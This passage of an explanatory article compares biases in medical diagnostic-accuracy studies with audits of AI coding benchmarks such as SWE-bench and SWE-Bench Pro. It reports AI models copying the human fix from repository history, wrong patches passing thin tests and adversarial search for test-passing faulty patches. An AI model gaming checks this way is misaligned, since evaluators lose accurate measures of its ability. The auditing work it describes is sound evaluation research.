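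Model A gets credit for its 600 right answers and for those 200 errors, so it scores 80%. Model B can get credit for a right answer only on the 800 questions where the key is right, and it answers 60% of those correctly, or 480. If its wrong answers never match Model A's, it scores 48%. The two models are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 32 points.

The gap depends on how many of Model A's errors the editor misses.

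| Share of A's errors missed | Model A | Model B | A perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 64% | 57.6% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 48% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 36% | 60% |

Even an editor who catches nine errors in ten creates a gap of more than 6 points. If the editor misses half of Model A's errors, Model A ties with a model that answers everything correctly, and if the editor misses more than half, Model A scores higher. This threshold is the same however accurate Model A is. With a fully corrected key, the perfect model leads by the number of errors Model A made, and each error left in the key cuts that lead by two, because it adds one to Model A's count and takes one from the perfect model's.

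The assumption that wrong answers never coincide is reasonable for open-ended questions but too strong for multiple choice. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly, Model B would match about 27 of the errors in the key and score roughly 51%. A model that makes many of the same mistakes as Model A, perhaps because the two share training data, would match more of the errors and score higher. A model with exactly Model A's mistakes would also score 80%. A key made this way therefore favours Model A and, to a lesser degree, models that make similar mistakes.

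### When the reference copies the judge

The same thing can happen to a judge. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, and the reference copies its verdict in a random 30% of cases and is true in the rest. The judge agrees with the reference in all of the copied cases and in 70% of the others:

measured agreement = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%

The extra 9 points are the judge's errors in the copied cases, which the reference now counts as correct. Weaker judges gain more. For example, a judge that is right half the time would score 65%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 93%. Of the four reference mistakes above, copying can introduce only those that agree with the judge, so incorporation bias raises both sensitivity and specificity.

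A rival judge does not have this advantage. If it is also right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it agrees with this reference in about 66% of cases. It would have to be right about 85% of the time to reach 79% agreement.

Copying is unlikely to be random, though. Human reviewers who can see a judge's verdict may copy it most when a case is hard, and hard cases are where the judge is most often wrong. If the judge is right in only 40% of the copied cases, copying hides 18 points of error and measured agreement is 88%. If reviewers copy it only in easy cases, where it is right 95% of the time, copying hides 1.5 points. The share of copied verdicts alone therefore doesn't determine how much they inflate measured agreement.

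A check can depend on the output even when the reviewer doesn't copy it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a milder fault, diagnostic review bias, in which a positive index test leads readers to search the reference scan more carefully for disease.

Hiding the judge's verdict from reviewers stops them from copying it, but may also take away information they need. The protocol for a trial of bowel scans, *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, notes that showing the scans to its expert panel could inflate the scans' measured accuracy, while leaving them out could make the panel's diagnoses worse. In the judge example, if reviewers worked without the verdict and erred on 15% of cases, independently of the judge, measured agreement would be 64%, which is 6 points too low, compared with 9 points too high when reviewers copied.

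### Telling the two faults apart

In differential verification, the result under study influences which check an output gets, while in incorporation bias it influences the check's answer. Giving every output the same check removes differential verification, but it does not fix the edited key, which was already the same for both models on all 1,000 questions. Hiding earlier results from the reviewers can remove incorporation bias, but an auditor who receives only the failures will still arrive at 64%, even without knowing that they are failures.

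Correlated errors can look like incorporation bias but need a different remedy. Alkhattab and Bokhary separate the two in their review of dental AI. When a model and a human reader work from the same X-ray, both miss a lesion that the image doesn't show, even if neither has seen the other's result. Hiding the model's output from the reader doesn't prevent this. Only a reference based on information that the model didn't have can reveal the lesion.

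One study can have both faults. In the earlier example, the auditor reviews only the checker's 480 failures, and the other 520 outputs keep their pass. When this is used to measure the model, it is differential verification, and it gives a pass rate of 64%. If someone then uses the same final labels to measure the checker, the reference for the 520 passes is the checker's own verdict. Its 40 false accepts are therefore counted as correct, and its specificity comes out at 100% instead of 90%. Its sensitivity comes out at 520 out of 640, or 81%.

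If the auditor also reads the checker's reasons for each failure, and wrongly accepts them for half of the 120 right outputs the checker failed, the auditor overturns only 60 of those failures. The model's score is then 58%, which is closer to the true 60% than the 64% it gets with a blind auditor. But the checker's measured sensitivity rises to 90%, 10 points above its true value.

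## What medical research has measured

Medical researchers can sometimes check a test against both a poor reference standard and a better one in the same patients. Kohn and colleagues rework one such case, a study of whooping cough by Strebel and colleagues. The traditional reference standard for whooping cough is a bacterial culture, which rarely gives a false positive but misses many infections. Strebel's team tested 212 patients with coughing fits using culture, a blood test for antibodies, and PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA. They concluded that 27 had the disease. PCR found 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. But PCR found 5 of the 8 patients with a positive culture, so using culture alone as the reference standard would have given a sensitivity of 62.5%.

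If the two tests missed patients independently, PCR should have found about 3 of those 8. It found more, possibly because patients with mild or early disease are hard for both tests to detect. But with only eight patients, independent tests would overlap at least this much about one time in eleven. The 37% estimate also depends on PCR and culture having given no false positives. If PCR gave some, its true sensitivity was lower still.

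PCR's specificity would have fallen much less, from 100% to 97.5%, because the 5 infections that PCR found and culture missed would have counted as false positives. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) cites work by Whiting and colleagues in which imperfect references often affected sensitivity more than specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a possible exception, a study of chest CT for COVID-19 that used a single PCR test as its reference and reported a specificity of only 25%. PCR can miss early infections, and the researchers acknowledged that this might have made the specificity too low.

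### Retesting only the disagreements

Laboratories that evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea often use discrepant analysis, which means rechecking only the samples on which the new test and the reference test disagree. The whooping cough data show how this method can go wrong.

| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| PCR positive | 5 | 5 |
| PCR negative | 3 | 199, of whom 14 had the disease |

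Suppose someone had retested only the 8 disagreements with a perfect test. All 8 patients had the disease, so there would be 13 known cases, of which PCR had found 10. PCR's measured specificity would rise to 100%, which is correct under Strebel's assumptions. Its measured sensitivity would rise from 62.5% to 77%, more than double the true figure, because both tests missed another 14 patients with the disease, who count as agreements and would not be retested.

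Hadgu raised this objection in 1996, and Miller followed in 1998 with a paper subtitled "When two wrongs don't make a right". In *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*, Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016) describe a wider bias, in which patients whose test results disagree are more likely to get the better check. They describe retesting only disagreements as the most extreme form of this bias.

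Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that culture results needed correcting because a better test would otherwise be marked wrong for every infection it detected that culture had missed. The whooping cough data partly support both sides, because discrepant analysis corrects the estimate of specificity but makes the estimate of sensitivity worse.

The revisions can be modest. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* compares a laboratory's own PCR with a fluorescent antibody test. Resolving the disagreements by another method raised PCR's measured sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5% and its specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%. Much error can remain after a small revision, because mistakes that both tests make don't enter the calculation.

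Researchers still use discrepant analysis despite the criticism. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* reports accuracy after DNA sequencing of the specimens with discordant results. In *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system*, the new test disagreed with the reference on 53 of 313 specimens. The researchers ran a third test on 52 of them, and it agreed with the new test on 34. But the third test was another PCR on the same DNA preparation, so it would also have failed if the DNA had been lost in preparation. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a review of this field, warns that discrepant analysis may have made published accuracy figures too high.

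*Evaluation of the Performance of the Cobas CT/NG Test* uses a fairer design. The researchers ran four tests on each specimen and judged each test against a standard made from the results of the other three, so no test's result counted towards its own standard. In almost 1,200 urine samples from men, three of the tests had sensitivities for chlamydia between 98.3% and 99.2%. However, all four tests detect the bacterium's genetic material, so they could all miss an infection that leaves too little of it in the urine.

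### When the result decides who gets the better check

Kohn and colleagues discuss an extreme case of partial verification, a study of 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed for suspected appendicitis. The reference standard was the surgeon's finding during the operation. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5%. These figures make the pain look useless as a sign of appendicitis because children without it rarely reached surgery, and so were rarely included in the study. The figures therefore reflect how surgeons chose patients and provide little evidence of how well the pain predicts appendicitis.

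Researchers can follow up patients who don't get the reference test instead of excluding them, but follow-up is a weaker reference. In *Elbow extension test to rule out elbow fracture*, Appelboam, Reuben and colleagues tested whether people who can fully straighten an injured elbow can go without an x-ray. All 647 adults who couldn't straighten the elbow had an x-ray. The 311 who could were meant to get a telephone call after 7 to 10 days instead, and an x-ray only if they still had problems. Staff x-rayed 58 of them anyway, mostly because temporary workers had misunderstood the protocol or didn't know about it.

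That mistake made it possible to estimate how many fractures follow-up missed. The 58 x-rays showed 2 fractures, a rate of about 3.5%, while follow-up of the other 253 adults found only 3, or 1.2%. Kohn and colleagues treat the 58 as a random sample and estimate that follow-up missed about 6 fractures. Adding these lowers the test's sensitivity only slightly, from 98.4% to 96.6%, and its specificity from 47.7% to 47.2%, but it raises the number of fractures the test missed from 5 to 11. Missed fractures are the main danger of a rule for skipping x-rays.

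The estimate of 6 is rough because 2 out of 58 is compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 12%. Some of the extra fractures might also have healed without treatment. A telephone call is a reasonable check for injuries that need attention but a poor check for whether a patient has any fracture at all.

The study's results for children are harder to interpret, because doctors could x-ray any child they chose. Among the children who could straighten the elbow, x-rays at the first visit showed fractures in 12 out of 123, and follow-up found none in the other 164. If the children who had x-rays were typical, follow-up missed about 16 fractures. If doctors x-rayed the children whose elbows worried them most, it may have missed none. The doctors' discretion left this gap in the evidence, which mistakes by temporary staff had partly filled for adults.

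PIOPED, a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), shows how the same missing checks can distort different figures. Its reference standard was an angiogram, an invasive x-ray of the blood vessels. According to *Value of the ventilation/perfusion scan in acute pulmonary embolism* (1990), 931 patients had a scan and 755 had an angiogram. Kohn and colleagues report that 131 scans looked normal or nearly normal and only 55 of those patients had an angiogram. That is 42%, compared with 88% of patients with abnormal scans.

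The 1990 paper gives the scan a specificity of 10%, which matches the 50 patients with normal-looking scans among the 480 whose angiograms showed no clot. This figure is too low because it leaves out 76 patients with normal-looking scans who never had an angiogram. The researchers did include those 76 when they estimated how far a doctor could trust a normal-looking scan. They counted them as free of embolism because none developed one during follow-up, so 126 of the 131 normal-looking scans were right, or 96%. The researchers made clear that this was an upper bound, since angiograms might have found clots in some of the 76. Among only the patients who had angiograms, 50 of the 55 normal-looking scans were right, or 91%, which may be too low if doctors had ordered angiograms for the patients who worried them most.

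### When the reviewers have seen the result

In *Rapid Measurement of B-Type Natriuretic Peptide* (2002), Maisel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues studied a blood test for heart failure in 1,586 emergency patients who were short of breath. Two cardiologists diagnosed each patient from their records, without seeing the blood test result. They did see a radiologist's reading of the chest x-ray, and a normal x-ray was one of the findings that could confirm that a patient did not have heart failure.

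The paper then names an enlarged heart on the x-ray as the best clinical predictor of heart failure, with an accuracy of 81%. Kohn and colleagues think this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight. Their objection also applies to other findings in the records, such as a history of heart failure, which had an accuracy of 75%.

This problem is common in some fields. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of a blood test for infection in newborns, found that 10 of 18 studies compared it with a test that was part of the reference standard. When the reference standard can't be independent of the test, *Diagnostic Contribution of Histopathology in Medicolegal Autopsy* suggests instead measuring how often microscopy changes pathologists' minds, by recording their opinions before and after they look through the microscope. This doesn't show how often the changes are right.

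### How large the biases are

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) compared studies with and without various design faults, using 31 meta-analyses that covered 487 studies of medical tests. Only one of the 487 had no design faults. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a patient with the disease tests positive divided by the odds that a patient without it does. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, those odds are 4 and 0.25, so the diagnostic odds ratio is 16. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is how many times higher the diagnostic odds ratio is, on average, in studies with a given fault than in studies without it.

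| Feature of the study | Studies | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Differential verification | 99 | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Partial verification | 34 | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |
| Incorporation | 24 | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| Retrospective data collection | 106 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) |
| Severe cases compared with healthy people | 5 | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |

With a ratio of 1.6, a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity would appear to have about 83.5% of each. The intervals for all three verification faults include 1, so these data are compatible with no average effect. Catalog of Bias repeats the 60% increase for differential verification without mentioning that its interval includes 1.

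An earlier study of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues (1999) found that differential verification roughly doubled the odds ratio. Rutjes and colleagues left out every meta-analysis that Lijmer's team had used, so the two estimates are independent, and their intervals overlap. The estimates differ more in certainty than in direction. Lijmer's team assumed that a fault has the same effect on every medical question, while Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary, which widened their intervals even though they had more studies. Letting it vary seems better here, because the effect of differential verification did vary between meta-analyses, and an average can hide large errors in opposite directions.

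Lijmer's team also found that studies that recruited patients and healthy people separately reported odds ratios three times as high as other studies did. Rutjes and colleagues estimated an even larger increase for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people, but a factor of only 1.1 for other designs of this type.

The small figure for partial verification is also misleading because partial verification raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and the two changes can cancel out in the odds ratio. Catalog of Bias cites a meta-analysis of a stool test for bowel cancer in which pooled sensitivity was 70% in studies with verification bias and 36% in studies without it. Specificity was 88% with the bias and 96% without it. The odds ratios are about 17 and 13.5, which differ by a factor of less than 1.3, although the test appears to find most cancers in one group of studies and miss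 most of them in the other. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the example shows that odds ratios can be similar even when sensitivity differs widely.

Karch and colleagues simulated one test in 378 scenarios. The test detects a protein in spinal fluid called 14-3-3, which can indicate Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. Only an autopsy can confirm the diagnosis, and few patients have one. For living patients, doctors use a set of criteria that includes the 14-3-3 test.

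In the scenario that the researchers considered most realistic, the test had a true specificity of 70%. Using autopsies alone gave an estimate of about 47%, because 54% of the false positives had an autopsy but only 21% of the true negatives did. The estimate was about 5 points too high when the criteria were used, either for every patient or only for those without an autopsy. Across all the scenarios, estimates of specificity ranged from 24 points too low with autopsies alone to 20 points too high with the criteria.

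Incorporation bias usually inflates accuracy, but the simulation also produced an exception. The 14-3-3 test's sensitivity, measured against the criteria, was too high in more than three quarters of scenarios but too low in some, by as much as 26 points. It could be too low because the criteria sometimes diagnosed the disease in people who didn't have it, and the test's correct negative results for those people were counted as missed cases.

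These errors could change which test doctors use. A US study from 2012 relied on autopsies and put the specificity of 14-3-3 at 40%. Karch and colleagues point out that if the true figure was 70%, a rival test with a specificity of 50% could have replaced 14-3-3. They estimate that in Germany the switch could have led doctors to misdiagnose about 1,000 more people a year, some of whom would have had treatable conditions.

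### Learning from a biased study

Kohn and colleagues argue that a flawed study can still be useful if the direction of its bias is known. Their example is a study of whether plain x-rays can detect a blocked or broken shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the final diagnosis by neurosurgeons, who had used the x-rays to make it. This should have inflated the x-rays' measured sensitivity. Because the sensitivity was still too low, Kohn and colleagues conclude that a normal x-ray can't rule out a faulty shunt.

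That reasoning is sound if the reference makes few other mistakes. For example, in Karch and colleagues' exception, any fault that the surgeons wrongly diagnosed despite a normal x-ray would have made the x-ray's sensitivity look lower than it was.

The same approach makes part of the heart failure study usable. The blood test was 83% accurate, compared with 81% for heart size on the x-ray and 73% and 67% for two standard scoring systems. The cardiologists could see the results of both scoring systems. The bias favoured the x-ray and the scores, so the blood test's lead over them was probably larger than these figures suggest.

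### Limits of the comparison with AI

AI models can adapt to a check when developers train them on its verdicts, so a false accept rate measured before training may underestimate the rate afterwards. X-rays of broken elbows don't have this problem, because a fracture doesn't become harder to see as hospitals use more x-rays.

The closest parallel in these medical studies to training a model against a checker is a change in who takes the test. Karch and colleagues report that requests to the German reference centre for spinal fluid tests rose from 200 to 6,000 a year, and that the mix of other diseases among the patients changed. Researchers worried that these changes had made the 14-3-3 test less accurate. But the patients weren't selected for their ability to fool the test, as a model's outputs are during such training.

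In other ways, AI outputs are easier to check. A stored program stays the same until someone checks it, whereas appendicitis can clear up before anyone confirms it. Evaluators can also send a random sample of both passes and failures to the best available check, and the main obstacle is usually cost. In medicine, the PIOPED researchers apparently couldn't justify an invasive angiogram for every patient with a normal scan, and families usually decide whether an autopsy takes place.

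## Audits of unit tests

Anyone who has kept an AI system's patches can run new tests on them years later. Several groups have audited the benchmarks SWE-bench, its subset SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-Bench Pro in this way or by rereading the existing tests. All three grade patches in much the same way.

### How the grading works

Each task comes from a change that developers made to a real project. The benchmark's builders restore the project to its state before that change. They give the AI system the old code and a description of the problem, but not the tests or the developers' patch.

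OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two sets of tests used to grade a patch, which must pass both. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch, as a sign that it solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and must still pass after the patch, as a sign that it hasn't broken anything else.

The fail-to-pass tests usually come from the same change as the human fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that developers wrote most of them to confirm that one fix worked, not to accept every working fix. SWE-Bench Pro's builders tried to make up for this. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts write a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, which should give an AI system enough detail without dictating how to write the code. People also check that the tests are relevant and give stable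 results.

Some mistakes come from the software that runs the tests and reads their results. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues ran all the projects' test files on passing patches from three AI systems, and an average of 7.8% failed. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a fault in the script that reads the test logs. In one Django task, a test's log entry ran over two lines, and the script recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Repairing the script changed the lists of required tests in 271 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

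### A thin test suite and a strict one

One task was to make PolyFit, a function in the Python charting library Seaborn, handle missing values. PolyFit fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the benchmark's test uses data in which x and y are both missing. A patch by an IBM agent removes missing values from x and y separately, then stops with an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch passes the benchmark's test but fails when only x has a missing value, a case that Yu, Zhu and colleagues added to the tests.

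A Django task has the opposite fault. The form element SelectDateWidget crashed when someone submitted a very large year, month or day, and the task description requires only that it stop crashing. But the test passes only if the element returns exactly "0-0-0". A patch that returns the submitted values, as the element already does for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

It is harder to prove that a test suite is too strict than that it is too thin. One wrong patch that passes shows that a suite is too thin, but a patch that fails may itself be wrong. Someone has to judge whether it is correct from a description that was never meant to be precise. Aggarwal and Hu note that people have found overly strict tests mainly through expert review, while automated methods for finding thin ones have existed for years.

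### Adding tests

Liu and colleagues, who caught ChatGPT's unsorted list, built an early version of such a method in 2023. Their EvalPlus gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. According to *Checking the Checkers*, pass rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each task. The better reference was a larger set of inputs, with the right outputs supplied by a human solution. The human solutions also needed checking, because 11% of HumanEval's were faulty.

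HumanEval's tasks are short functions, so generating more inputs for them is fairly easy. Adding tests to SWE-bench is harder because a patch can change several files in a large project, and a test writer first has to work out where a new test belongs. UTBoost uses GPT-4o to pick out likely files, then functions, then lines, and to write tests for them. It then runs each test on the human fix and on an AI patch that passed the original tests. If the results differ, two of the researchers read both patches and decide whether the original tests were insufficient.

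They found 26 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of the 584 passing patches that AI systems had submitted for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests. The new tests and the repaired script together exposed 169 wrong patches. The two methods overlapped on only about two of these, so reading the logs correctly caught nearly half of them. On the December 2024 leaderboard, Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and lost its sole lead, because second-placed devlo fell only from 54.2% to 53.6%.

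In the UTBoost audit, Amazon's agent lost 7 of its 275 passes, or 2.5%. The later SWE-ABS tests failed about a fifth of the passing patches. For SWE-ABS, Yu, Cao and colleagues searched more actively for wrong patches. They traced which code each fix affects and wrote tests for the parts that the original tests never reached. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and wrote further tests to reject those. The two audits covered different AI systems, so the test suites don't explain the whole difference, but UTBoost probably missed many wrong patches. A review may find few false accepts only because it didn't try the inputs that would expose them.

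Deliberate attacks also expose gaps in the original tests. In a study that *Checking the Checkers* covers, an attacker that could keep revising its attempts found wrong patches that passed the original tests for 28.5% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified. This figure is the share of tasks where an attack succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary patches pass by mistake.

New tests can also be worse than old ones. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) describes tests that AI agents wrote for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. One set of these tests exposed 589 faulty programs that the official tests had accepted. But on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2% of the faulty ones, while the official tests caught 93.6%. Replacing the official tests would therefore have let through some faulty programs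 that the official tests caught, so it is safer to use both.

However, adding tests can cause false rejects. *Checking the Checkers* also reports a study in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected even the human fix. Running new tests on the human fix first catches these, but it doesn't catch tests that accept the human fix and reject other correct patches. On MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed a longer test suite were wrong.

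### Comparing a patch with the human fix

Wang and colleagues looked directly for differences in behaviour. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the human fix and an AI patch, and prompts it to write a test that only one of them passes. PatchDiff focuses on up to ten functions that lead to the changed code. They used it to find the test with an imaginary coordinate that exposed CodeStory's SymPy patch.

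PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches, but a difference needn't be a mistake. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand, using the tests, the description and the project's code, and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. In almost half of the 77, the AI system had made a similar change to the developers' in a slightly different way. In another 27%, it had changed more of the program's behaviour than they had. The researchers estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, compared with almost 30% if every difference were counted as a mistake. By their estimate, the wrong patches raised the three systems' scores by around 6 points.

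In both PatchDiff and UTBoost, the better reference is therefore the human fix together with a person who decides which differences matter. Neither method can expose an AI patch that repeats a mistake in the human fix, because the two patches then behave alike. Both methods start from patches that passed the tests, so they can only lower a score.

In the Django task, the human fix returns "0-0-0", so PatchDiff could easily produce a test that requires "0-0-0" and fails a sensible alternative. Only the person reading the result could tell that the description never asked for "0-0-0". Yu, Cao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by writing tests that don't depend on details peculiar to the human fix, but it is hard to know how well they succeeded without carefully reviewing the patches they rejected.

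### Counting broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in early 2026, when its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described similar faults in the older benchmark. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit of 731 public tasks. A filter picked out 286 of the tasks, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to the project's code examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task.

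The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds: tests that are too strict, task descriptions that omit something the tests require, task descriptions that mislead, and tests that check too little. It gives a separate share for the last kind, so the combined share of the other three can be found by subtraction.

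| Main fault, as a share of all 731 tasks | Agents' review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Tests too strict, or description incomplete or misleading | about 23% | about 25% |
| All broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |

The two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks are likely to fail correct patches, and they differ mostly on how many have tests that check too little. According to Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, overly strict tests were the most common fault. In one example, the task description specifies one space before a vertical bar in a program's output but the hidden test requires two, so a patch that follows the description fails.

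The better reference in this audit was the opinion of five engineers who had read the description, the tests and the human fix. Their opinion is a good reference for whether a test requires more than its description states. However, the procedure weakened it in two ways. The engineers first formed their own opinions but could consult the automated analysis before settling on a label, so the two reviews aren't fully independent. Also, nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks, which are all counted as sound in the 34.1% figure. The filter was based on models' attempts and how they failed. Thin tests produce passes instead of suspicious failures, so they may be more common than the figures in either column indicate.

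Some tasks called "broken" can still be passed. If no patch could pass the 25% of tasks with strict tests or faulty descriptions, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best models had already reached 80.3%. Aggarwal and Hu suggest that an AI system can guess an unstated detail, infer it from the project's code or remember it from training. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives a reason to take the last possibility seriously, quoting a footnote in which OpenAI warned of "evidence of memorization" beside a SWE-Bench Pro score. Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI published its overall finding without the labels for each task, so outsiders can't check them or recalculate scores with the broken tasks removed.

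### Loosening strict tests

Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that are too strict. They gave two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write would pass. They flagged a task when both judges answered no, which happened for 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro.

Unlike most audits, this one measured its judges' error rates. On tasks that the researchers hadn't used to develop the prompt, the judges flagged 89% of those that human reviewers had found too strict and 4% of those that looked fine. On SWE-Bench Pro, they flagged only 78% of the too-strict tasks. Their false-positive rate there is unknown, because the researchers had no Pro tasks that they could safely call fine. If that rate is also 4%, the Rogan-Gladen correction raises the 35% to about 42%.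 If it is 15%, the correction lowers the 35% to about 32%. The labelled tasks were also clear cases, so the judges probably do worse on borderline ones.

The 35% is close to the engineers' 34.1%, but the agreement is weak support for either number, because the engineers' figure includes thin tests and the two audits could have flagged different tasks.

For evidence beyond reading alone, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict requirements in flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The loosened tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the human fix and the patches that had passed before. The researchers then regraded failed patches from the top 30 submissions, excluding any that had broken a pass-to-pass test. As a control, they did the same for tasks that neither judge had flagged.

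| | Flagged tasks | Unflagged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 417 |
| Now pass, if the model saw the judges' reasons | 61% | not applicable |
| Now pass, if it saw no reasons and could leave tests alone | 49% | 0% |
| Now pass, if it had to loosen something | not applicable | 29% |

The control matters because weakening any test lets more patches pass. Of the 120 patches that passed after forced loosening, 96 came from five tasks. The researchers read some of these patches and found that, in four of the five tasks, they fixed the reported case but missed a related one. So a patch that passes a loosened test may still be wrong, and the 61% is an upper limit on the share that the original tests wrongly rejected. The 0% is less impressive than it looks, because the model that left all the unflagged tests unchanged was also one of the two judges that hadn't flagged them.

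If all the newly passing patches counted as correct, the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks each, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. The SWE-ABS audit would remove about 73 tasks per submission, or 15 points. The first audit covers only failures and the second only passes, so the original scores may be closer to the truth than the scores after either audit.

### Datacurve's error rates

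A count of broken tasks doesn't measure how often a benchmark grades a patch wrongly, since a strict test may still pass most of the patches it is run on. Datacurve, a startup, tried to measure this directly in May 2026. VentureBeat reported that the company drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and compared the tests' verdicts with those of an LLM judge. It found 8.5% false accepts and 24% false rejects. In one case, the test tried to import a private helper function that the developers had reorganised, so an AI system that solved the problem without that function failed.

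It isn't clear what the 8.5% and 24% are percentages of. VentureBeat also gives an overall error rate of 32%, which is roughly their sum, and this suggests that they are shares of all the patches reviewed. If 8.5% of wrong patches had passed and 24% of right ones had failed, the overall rate would lie between the two figures. If they are shares of all patches and half of the patches passed, for example, then about 66% were right, and the tests failed 37% of the right patches and passed 25% of the wrong ones. J would then be about 0.39, compared with 0.68 if the figures are shares of the wrong and right patches respectively.

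Datacurve treated the LLM judge's verdict as the truth, which made its reference weaker than OpenAI's. If the tests correctly rejected a faulty patch but the judge approved it, Datacurve counted a false reject. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-Bench Pro, because it was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. On DeepSWE, the same comparison gave 0.3% false accepts and 1.1% false rejects. This is some evidence that the judge was accurate, because a judge that made many random mistakes would have disagreed with DeepSWE's tests more often too. But patches for SWE-Bench Pro may be harder to judge, especially where the description is vague.

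Faros AI, which sells its own method of scoring code with an LLM judge, shows how such disagreements can arise. On about 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, it found 152 patches that had failed the tests but that its judge scored above the average passing patch. It then had an LLM sort these patches by the cause of the disagreement. Only 23% were working solutions that differed from the human fix. Another 47% were near misses, with the right idea but a fault such as a broken import. Most of the rest either had faults that the judge should have caught or broke something else. The 23% doesn't carry over to Datacurve's audit, because Faros AI's judge gives partial credit and so approves near misses more readily than a judge that has to answer yes or no. Still, a patch that fails its tests may well be faulty even if an LLM judge approves it.

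The sample is also effectively smaller than its total of about 900 patches, because these come from 30 attempts at each of only 30 tasks, and one bad test can affect every attempt at its task. If 10 of the 30 tasks had bad tests, the 95% interval for the share of such tasks in the whole benchmark would run from 19% to 51%.

Datacurve's audit found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the human fix and copied it in more than 12% of their reviewed attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. They could do this because the benchmark gave AI systems a copy of the project with its full history, including the fix. A copied fix is correct code, so better tests wouldn't catch it, but it doesn't show that the model can solve the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its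 index of coding agents in June 2026 for this reason. After the switch, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

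## Audits of machine-checked proofs

Unlike a set of unit tests, a proof covers every case, and software can check each of its steps. In Lean, a person or AI system writes a theorem's statement as code and then writes its proof, often using tactics, which are small programs that fill in routine steps. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and its kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic and earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof.

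*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how a Lean benchmark score is produced. Someone translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal statement. A model writes a proof, Lean's kernel passes or fails it, and other software counts the passes. The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Mistakes can enter during the translation or the counting, and occasionally in the kernel.

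### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug is one that lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to "prove" any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

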